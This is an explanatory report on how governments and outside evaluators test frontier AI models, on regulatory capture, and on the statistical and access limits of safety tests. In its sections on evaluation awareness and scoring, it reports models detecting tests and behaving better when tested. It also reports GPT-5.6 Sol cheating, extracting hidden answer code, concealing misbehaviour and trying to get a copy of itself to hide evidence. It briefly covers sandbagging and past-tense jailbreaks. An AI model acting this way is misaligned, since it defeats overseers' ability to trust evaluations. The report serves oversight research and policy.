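China combines compulsory reviews with voluntary testing by institutes close to the government. Since August 2023, national rules have required companies to complete a security assessment for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, let a company do the assessment itself or hire a third party. The company needed a bank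 of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample checked by its staff had to be acceptable.

Officials did not rely on the companies' results alone. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that staff of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, were putting questions to companies' models as part of a mandatory review. However, the 31 risks mostly concern content, such as politically forbidden material, discrimination and violations of privacy, so a model could pass without anyone finding out whether it could break into a power station's computers.

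The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, works with developers on a more voluntary basis. It helps lead the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which brings together companies and researchers. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed the alliance's AI Safety Commitments, which called for measures including red-teaming. CAICT and its alliance partners also developed a safety benchmark and used it to test models.

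In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for some of the more extreme risks, such as hacking, help with biological weapons and self-replication. It concluded that none had crossed its red lines, the thresholds it considers intolerable. The laboratory also develops models, so it has some of the same conflicts of interest as a company that tests its own products.

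A foreign government would find it hard to treat these testers as independent of the Chinese state, and CAICT's parent ministry is responsible for promoting the technology industry. The United States has a milder version of the same problem, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and recent name changes added "innovation" to its title.

### Testers who need the developers' goodwill

The most obvious objection to the British and American institutes is that developers can refuse or delay cooperation, as the UK institute found in its early months. Defenders can answer that governments, unlike private evaluators, can require cooperation by law, as the EU has done.

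Legal access does not entirely solve the problem, because an evaluator may still need the developer's help to get the best performance out of a model. A company could hand over a model but be slow to explain how to use it. The AI Office can at least demand information and penalise companies that refuse.

Voluntary testing may also be more stable than it looks, because developers benefit from it. OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The company may value a credible outside check, and it may also prefer a familiar civilian tester to the NSA, which might delay its releases. Whatever the company's reasons, CAISI has a powerful supporter whose products it tests.

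### Testers who answer to politicians

Government testers might also find it hard to reach conclusions that their political superiors dislike. In April 2026, the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he became CAISI's director. Hindustan Times reported that some officials linked the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor left after a few months, and CAISI had no permanent director in early November.

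By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and closer ties to the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross at the White House. In November, two former officials described an informal arrangement like this to the Associated Press, in the article ABC News carried. Critics worried that the White House might alter or suppress findings out of deference to the technology industry.

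A White House official defended the October plan, saying it would fix coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and perhaps money. They may be right, but influence does little to address the critics' concern, because a tester can have the president's attention and still be unable to publish a result that the president finds inconvenient.

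Officials could also use testing to reward or punish companies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label. A company might therefore reasonably doubt whether a secret verdict was only about its model, although none of this shows that an official has rigged a test.

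The usual remedy for political pressure on a government tester is to protect it by law, with a fixed term for its director and a duty to publish its results. Private evaluators also face pressure, but from the companies. A developer under pressure to release a model and a government in a dispute with that developer have different reasons to distort a result, which is an argument for having more than one tester.

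### Secret benchmarks

There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass, and attackers might learn something from a detailed test of hacking ability. But secrecy also hides mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and authority to catch an error.

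Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and work with the agencies concerned. Because their outside work is restricted, they do not depend on money from developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

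This improvement seems to require few extra resources, though it would add some time to the process. It also weakens the claim that only a government body can use classified knowledge, since the assessors would work for a contractor. But the centres depend on government agencies for their funding, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the officials whose work they were checking.

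Even a perfectly accurate test would do little for the public if its results stayed secret. CAISI used to publish assessments of models' capabilities and relative performance, and in August members of Congress asked why it had stopped. The government could resume publishing its conclusions while keeping secret the test questions and any findings that would help an attacker.

### Small budgets

Governments also have trouble paying for this work. ABC News reported that CAISI had lost staff and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so CAISI's entire budget would pay for ten at most. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where salaries are higher than universities can match. Government laboratories also have difficulty matching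 those salaries.

A regulator can save money by making developers produce the evidence and checking only the doubtful parts, and the AI Office can appoint outside experts when it needs them. But a regulator still needs enough skilled staff to notice which parts are doubtful. The UK institute describes its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world, even though the UK's AI industry is much smaller than America's. This suggests that the American shortage is at least partly a choice about spending.

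## The case that industry evaluation weakens regulation

A government that believes developers already test their models well has less reason to hire its own testers or pass a law. Critics of industry evaluation see this as its main danger. Even good tests can lead officials to focus on the risks and remedies that developers have chosen, and can make binding rules look unnecessary. Hatheway argues that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences, and that safety should not depend on which chief executive is in charge.

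### Rigorous enough to trust, too new to legislate

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, give the most detailed version of this argument. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied file-sharing networks such as Napster in 2003 and saw software as a way to reduce the law's burden on a company. Wu distinguished avoidance mechanisms, which put an activity beyond the reach of an existing rule or make a breach harder to detect, from change mechanisms, which alter the rule itself. He thought of change mainly as lobbying, but Yew and Judge think technical measures can also change rules.

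Their examples of avoidance come from data protection. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to link online advertisements to purchases in shops. Google said that neither company could see the other's personally identifiable data, which supports an argument that laws protecting such data do not apply. The encryption may protect people's privacy while freeing the companies from some legal duties.

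Safety evaluations are one of their examples of change. Yew and Judge describe a loop:

1. A developer publishes a safety framework and presents the tests behind it as rigorous. Anthropic described its evaluations as providing "strong evidence" about a model's skills, and OpenAI called its own "science-backed".
2. When governments consider binding rules, developers stress how new the science is. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the practice was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. In 2024 Anthropic, responding to a California safety bill called SB 1047, called this newness "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".
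3. Governments and academics invest in the science, partly with industry money. For example, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help finance the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers.
4. This research makes evaluation look more rigorous, so the voluntary frameworks look like an adequate substitute for law.

Yew and Judge fear that government institutes will end up reassuring the public about a private safety system instead of making AI safe. They point out that the UK institute often does not disclose its results or whether companies acted on them. They also doubt that frameworks such as Anthropic's scaling policy change much, because Anthropic assured customers in 2023 that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude.

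The two halves of the loop are consistent, however, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's decisions but too unreliable to write into a statute. Anthropic also seems to have meant what it said about the science, since it later cited the ambiguity of its tests as a reason for dropping its pause pledge. Yew and Judge show that the argument suited the companies, but not that it changed any legislator's mind. They also acknowledge that the technologies they discuss may still protect people.

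Events since then have given their theory mixed support. The EU and several American states have adopted binding rules, so voluntary testing did not prevent them. But in Illinois, much of what the law now enforces is the framework that a developer wrote for itself.

### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Both conditions must hold, so the definition excludes bad laws that industry had no part in and good laws that industry asked for.

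In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory of regulatory capture, established companies welcome strict rules that keep out new competitors. Wei and colleagues also count weak rules, unenforced rules and underfunded agencies as capture. The experts they interviewed worried mostly about weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and two were sceptical. One thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

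Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and other non-profits, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy, invited them to add to it, and asked which were most relevant to AI. Two of the researchers independently coded the transcripts.

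| Channel | How industry uses it | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steers attention towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies officials, for example in private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shapes research through funding, jobs and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholds information from officials or shares it selectively | 9 |
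| Status | Benefits from deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influences journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Gives politicians money or other benefits | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Deliberately slows down an official process | 1 |
| Information overload | Sends officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Public records support the experts' concern about advocacy. Industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. That year, senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with industry.

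But the counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much influence companies gain through it. The list may also have prompted some answers. The sample was not random, and Wei and colleagues deliberately looked for harmful influence. At the time, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts could say little about enforcement.

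Interviews cannot establish what a law would have said if companies had stayed out of it, however well the experts are chosen. They are therefore better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of whether they succeed. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it had.

### Four routes to capture

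A company can set the agenda by getting officials to start from its own list of problems. One interviewee thought that announcements such as Anthropic's scaling policy and the 2023 White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Another complained that the focus on generating text and images drew attention away from AI in policing, surveillance and war. Tests can have a similar effect. Developers' frameworks concentrate on catastrophic risks, and the frontier AI laws in California and New York also leave out social harms. Legislators may simply have agreed that catastrophes matter most, so the overlap does not prove that developers chose the list for them.

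Companies can also control what officials know. An interviewee cited OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, when other developers normally released such data. Regulators cannot easily write or enforce a rule about something they do not understand. Another interviewee recalled that Facebook had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements, and said technology companies had sometimes broken old rules for ten years because enforcement officials did not understand what was happening.

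A third route is to move staff between the company and its overseer. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum. It might have got the second seat without the hire, and the experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in AI policy. Banning them would also do some harm, because governments need people who understand the technology. Wei and colleagues suggest stricter reviews of conflicts of interest and better pay for regulators.

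Finally, a company can accept a law in principle and weaken it in the technical details. According to one interviewee, companies tried to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act during negotiations so that fewer models would count as advanced. Another interviewee suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the work of AI standards bodies. Companies can usually afford to send more people to these bodies than civil society groups can. The White House Accord gives companies even more influence by leaving the standards to its signatories.

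### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Official investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX show how a regulator can lose track of a danger when a company does part of the regulator's work. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe, but it had delegated some of the checking to Boeing employees, whom it authorised to confirm that systems and designs met its requirements. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests while working for Boeing.

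The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reports that in 2013 one representative agreed to Boeing's plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid tougher certification requirements and extra pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and relying on faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the FAA. The repeated activation and the faulty data both contributed to the crashes.

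One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and found the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result, and no rule required it to.

The FAA also missed an important design change. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing failed to submit certification documents showing that it had made MCAS much more powerful. In a later audit, the inspector general's office (DOT OIG) found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough.

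The committee's Democratic staff called the FAA's failure "regulatory capture". They reported that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest, though in disputes over other safety issues. In response to the inspector general's first report, the committee's Republican leaders said that the FAA had followed its process but had relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now needed to re-evaluate (*Ranking members Graves & Graves statement*, Air Freight News, 2020). The FAA's administrator denied that the system was broken but conceded that it could be improved, Good Morning America reported.

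DOT OIG agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but this offers little reassurance given what the process missed. Concern about Boeing's influence was bipartisan. Staff of the Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions during the aircraft's recertification after the crashes.

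By Wei and colleagues' definition, the outcome plainly went against the public interest. It is harder to say how much of it resulted from Boeing's influence, because DOT OIG also blamed poor communication and inadequate guidance on adding new technology to old aircraft. The clearest lesson is that a regulator cannot question a change it does not know about. The FAA had this problem, and an AI regulator would too if a developer altered a model after an outside test.

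Aircraft certification differs from AI evaluation in several ways that limit the comparison. The FAA had the power to refuse certification and chose to delegate some of the work, whereas the American and British governments have never required frontier models to pass a safety test before release. Boeing's representatives checked designs against federal requirements, while AI developers mostly write their own thresholds. Governments could also ground the 737 MAX, as China, the EU and Canada did before the United States, but they cannot reliably recall an AI model whose weights have been stolen or published.

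These differences mostly make the situation in AI look worse. But the FAA had an excellent safety record before the crashes, according to DOT OIG, so the case does not show that delegating safety work to companies always fails.

### Influence without capture

The main reply to the critics is that industry can take part in policymaking without capturing it. Wei and colleagues agree, and consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable because regulators need technical knowledge. A former congressional staffer told them about a hearing with representatives of a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials with experience of preventing cybercrime. The representatives offered helpful information along with points that suited the company, so legislators who refused to hear them would have lost the helpful information too.

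Some developers have also backed mandatory audits, which counts against the claim that they use evaluation to avoid binding rules. The same staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because this costs it little and makes its competitors do the same. That would be self-interested, but it would be capture only if the resulting law were bad for the public. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support AI regulation much less in private than in public.

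To tell capture from legitimate influence, an investigator would need to know how and why a rule changed. Suppose an agency's technical staff recommend outside tests for every new frontier model, a developer objects, and the final rule makes the tests optional. The influence looks legitimate if the developer gave the agency evidence that others could check and that the agency would also have accepted from a university. It looks like capture if managers overruled their staff without new evidence and the change left the public less safe. A single case might be an honest mistake, but a series of unexplained reversals that all favoured developers would be much harder to excuse.

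A similar check applies to the argument that the science is too new. A developer that sincerely believes this should be able to say how reliable a test must be before a law can depend on it. If tests reach that standard and the developer still calls legislation premature, the critics' explanation becomes much more convincing.

Governments could make these comparisons possible by publishing early drafts of rules, companies' comments and the reasons for any changes. California's Government Operations Agency could do this as it writes its rules for IVOs. But drafts would show little about agenda-setting, which more interviewees named than any other channel, because they leave out options that nobody proposed.

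## What a test result can show about safety

Developers, private evaluators and government institutes mostly run the same kinds of tests, so none can offer more assurance than those tests support. Changing the evaluator may remove a conflict of interest but would not make a weak test more informative.

Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't, because a model's failure may only reflect weak elicitation or bad luck. But safety assurance usually requires showing that a model can't do something, such as help a novice build a weapon.

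### How much fifty failures prove

Suppose a model attempts a task 50 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. So at 95% confidence, the evaluators can rule out success rates above roughly 6%, but not lower ones.

A success rate of 6% might be quite dangerous, because an attacker who could keep trying would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding within a dozen attempts.

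As a rule of thumb, if an AI fails every attempt at a task, evaluators can rule out a success rate above 3 divided by the number of attempts. They need about 300 straight failures to rule out a rate above 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. This is easy with a quiz question but very expensive when each attempt takes an AI agent many hours. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles the real task. An attacker with better tools than the evaluators might have a higher success rate.

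### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

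In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the true success rate doubled from the earlier checkpoint's 3 in 10. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is 6.7% to 65.2% for the earlier checkpoint and 26.2% to 87.8% for the later one, so any rate between 26.2% and 65.2% is compatible with both results.

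Overlapping intervals do not prove that two rates are the same, so comparing the results directly is better. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. With 50 attempts each and the same success rates, the intervals would barely separate, at about 18% to 45% and 45% to 74%.

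A regulator could conclude from either result that Mythos Preview can sometimes take over a network like this one without human help. The two counts don't show that the later checkpoint was better, let alone twice as good, or that GPT-5.5, which also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, was exactly as capable as the earlier checkpoint.

AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The checkpoint finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. AISI is probably right about the improvement, but a regulator who saw only the headline numbers would have had little reason to believe it.

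The intervals also don't account for differences between the simulation and a real company. The model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders and was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems once someone had gained access. It drew no conclusion about whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

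### Whether the test measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability or tendency the evaluators want to measure. For example, AISI designed Cooling Tower to test whether models can attack operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck on ordinary IT systems, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial ones.

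*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a scoring method) from leading AI conferences. Of the papers presenting these benchmarks, 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such methods, readers could not tell whether a gap like the one between 3 and 6 successes was due to chance. Some flaws are easy to miss. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so scores on a mathematics benchmark that borrows its questions may not predict how models cope with harder numbers. The review covered published research benchmarks, so the percentages may not apply to developers' private tests for dangerous capabilities.

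If safety benchmarks measured what their names suggest, a model that did well on one test of bias would tend to do well on others. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively. Sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another AI model, was a better predictor of similar rankings than sharing a safety concept.

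One widely reported score for bias, BBQ-accuracy, correlated more closely with reasoning than with other bias benchmarks. A typical question mentions a man and a woman who often go to the gym, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage does not say. A model could get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues don't take the weak correlations as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept like bias may consist of several different things. They also left out tests with more than one exchange with the model, so we can infer little from their results about tests such as The Last Ones. But a regulator should be wary of a rule that requires developers to pass "a bias benchmark" without naming one. Even naming the benchmark may not be enough, since *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that changing the format could change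 measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Contamination occurs when test material, or something very similar, gets into a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer without having the skill the test was supposed to measure, as Astra did in one of OpenAI's hacking tests. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reused questions from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely. This figure measures exposure, not how much any model's score rose as a result.

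Even descriptions of tests can contaminate training data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models scored as safer on safety benchmarks after they were trained on invented documents about how evaluations work, although they never mentioned that they were being tested. As people publish more about safety testing, future models will probably learn more about it.

Weak elicitation, by contrast, lowers capability scores. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) on each of its shorter hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest of these tasks within the limit, and always solved all six without it. AISI knows that the limit makes models look less capable than they are, but keeps it because success rates would otherwise be too high to measure progress. For The Last Ones, it allowed 100 million tokens and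 expected models to do better with more.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is if evaluators refine their prompts on the same tasks they later test it on. The AI Security Institute avoids this by using separate sets of tasks for refining prompts and for testing.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. If the model then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the test will make it look safer than it is. Running more attempts won't correct this, because the same bias affects all of them.

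Models' awareness of being tested is hard to measure because they don't always mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports AISI's figures for two Claude models. When AISI asked them after the interaction, Opus 4.5 recognised evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. An evaluator who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have thought that awareness was declining.

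Evidence is mixed on how much models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in scheming. His *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) describes models that searched for files with names such as "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. It also discusses an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with suspicion of fake content. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that awareness had been improving its behaviour.

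Other researchers found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, reports that adding or removing remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of models with public weights made little difference to their answers. But in another study, such remarks led the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. The effect therefore seems to vary by model and test, and experiments with written remarks may miss awareness that a model doesn't express in writing.

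Evaluators may be able to reduce the difference between how a model behaves in tests and in ordinary use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, 2026), researchers trained a model to add a harmless kind of label to its code more often in tests. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did in ordinary use. They worked out the adjustment from the model before it learned the habit, so evaluators might not need to know in advance what a model does differently. But it is unclear how well this would work on a model with a more dangerous habit that nobody had deliberately taught it.

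For now, some insiders are pessimistic. NPR reported that OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models that believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators can also get very different results by scoring the same attempts differently. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

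| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a drawback. Counting them as failures could underestimate the model, which may also be able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes could greatly overestimate it, because finding the answer is often easier than doing the work. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

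METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it.

The choice of scoring rule would matter even more if a law used time horizons. If the threshold were 40 hours, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. Regulators would need to choose the rule before anyone saw the results, or developers would have an incentive to argue for whichever one suited them. AISI hopes eventually to define in advance which results would put a model over each of its thresholds.

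### From the test to real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Benchmarks often overstate how useful a model will be because real work is messier, and tests may miss dangerous abilities.

In one study that the report cites, researchers tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they did about as well on benchmarks as more reliable versions. In another case, people got around models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Evaluators can test for a problem like this once they know about it, but they can't anticipate every way people will use a model.

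The report also warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not necessarily mean the risk is low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources. Evaluators who get only a few days with a model should be especially careful about reassuring anyone.

### The case for imperfect tests

Defenders of current testing reply that a flawed test can still reveal a real problem. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit AI research group, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI, agreed that results are hard to apply outside the test setting. But he thinks there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks to pursue some goal beyond the task.

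GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI noticed incidents inside the company and told METR about them. METR found this somewhat reassuring, as a sign that OpenAI would probably also have noticed worse behaviour, such as a systematic attempt to gain power.

METR acknowledges that if a future model misbehaves much less, it may be safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents, GPT-5.6 Sol already tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Defenders of testing are right that tests find real failures, but that supports acting on bad results more than it supports being reassured by good ones.

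### What regulators can use tests for

Test results are strong enough evidence to serve as warnings. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A false alarm would have done far less harm than a missed danger. Trends can also provide a warning, even if each measurement is rough. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. A government can tell hospitals and power companies to improve their security without knowing the exact success rate.

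Evaluators can also use tests to compare models if they give each one the same tasks, tools and budget. AISI used its hacking tests to estimate that a recent open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Flaws that affect every model only partly cancel out in such a comparison. For example, AISI found that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older models do, so a tight token limit can make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

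Conditional approval is harder to justify, but it can be reasonable if the conditions are specific. A regulator could approve one version of a model, with certain tools and safeguards, and require new tests when any of these changed. METR reached a similarly limited conclusion about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor for two dangers, automated AI research and models that copy themselves and escape control, partly because OpenAI had made no risky changes to the model's design or training incentives. That reasoning would not necessarily apply to a model with a new design.

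The evidence does not support certifying a frontier model as safe. Established safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Even 3,000 straight failures at a dangerous task would only show that the model succeeds less than about 0.1% of the time under the test conditions, and only if it had not recognised the test and held back. A regulator could more honestly certify that an evaluator ran a named test on a particular version of a model and got a particular result.

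## What evaluators may see and what they may publish

A certificate that an evaluator ran a named test on a particular model means little if the evaluator had the wrong version, too little time or no right to publish unfavorable results. Developers' contracts with evaluators determine all three, and in 2026 enough of the terms became public to compare them.

### What each kind of access can show

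The simplest access is the public interface that any customer uses. It lets an evaluator check how the released product behaves for ordinary users, including whether its safeguards hold, but it is a poor way to find out what the underlying model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards can hide a model's full abilities, and that limits on the number of requests may stop evaluators from collecting enough data. Evaluators who must wait for the public release also cannot influence the decision to release.

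Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, and testing a version without safeguards solves much of this problem. SecureBio found that two models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the material in two of its biology tests, yet outscored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the questions they did answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it tested both a likely launch version and a "railfree" variant without safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the railfree variant beat every earlier model on a test involving the screening of DNA orders. It found an approach that evades certain screening systems, though a criminal would find it inconvenient to use. Evaluators need the railfree version to learn what someone who defeated the safeguards would get, and the launch version to learn how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

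A model's written reasoning can help explain why it failed a test. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. With only the final answers, METR would have found it much harder to tell whether the model was unable to do a task or was underperforming on purpose. But a model's written reasoning does not always show that it has recognised a test.

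Prompting a model can't settle some safety claims, because they concern how the developer made it. Thezvi reports that Apollo Research plans to check whether OpenAI's training gave its models an incentive to work against their developers' intentions. For that, Apollo needs training data and records of how OpenAI intervened during training. Logs of a model's work inside the company also matter, because a model could behave well in every test but badly while writing code for the company's engineers, and only the company has a record of that code.

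Internal documents and conversations with staff can show whether a company follows its own rules. For a 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees "help you find your blind spots". For example, an evaluator might never ask about a cancelled test unless somebody who had worked on it mentioned it.

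### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues' paper, published in January 2026, offers a common vocabulary for these arrangements. It separates three things that a developer can grant or refuse independently: access to the model, information about it, and time. It then combines them into three access levels:

- **AL1:** Evaluators get "black-box" access, meaning that they send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the reasoning. They receive minimal information about the model. This might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
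- **AL2:** Evaluators get "grey-box" access to some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, along with substantial information. This might suit a release with a significant jump in capability.
- **AL3:** Evaluators get "white-box" access to all of the model's internal workings. They can train it further themselves, and they receive comprehensive information. This might suit a step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

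These levels describe only the access an evaluator receives, and an evaluator with excellent access could still do careless work. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels instead grade confidence in the conclusion.

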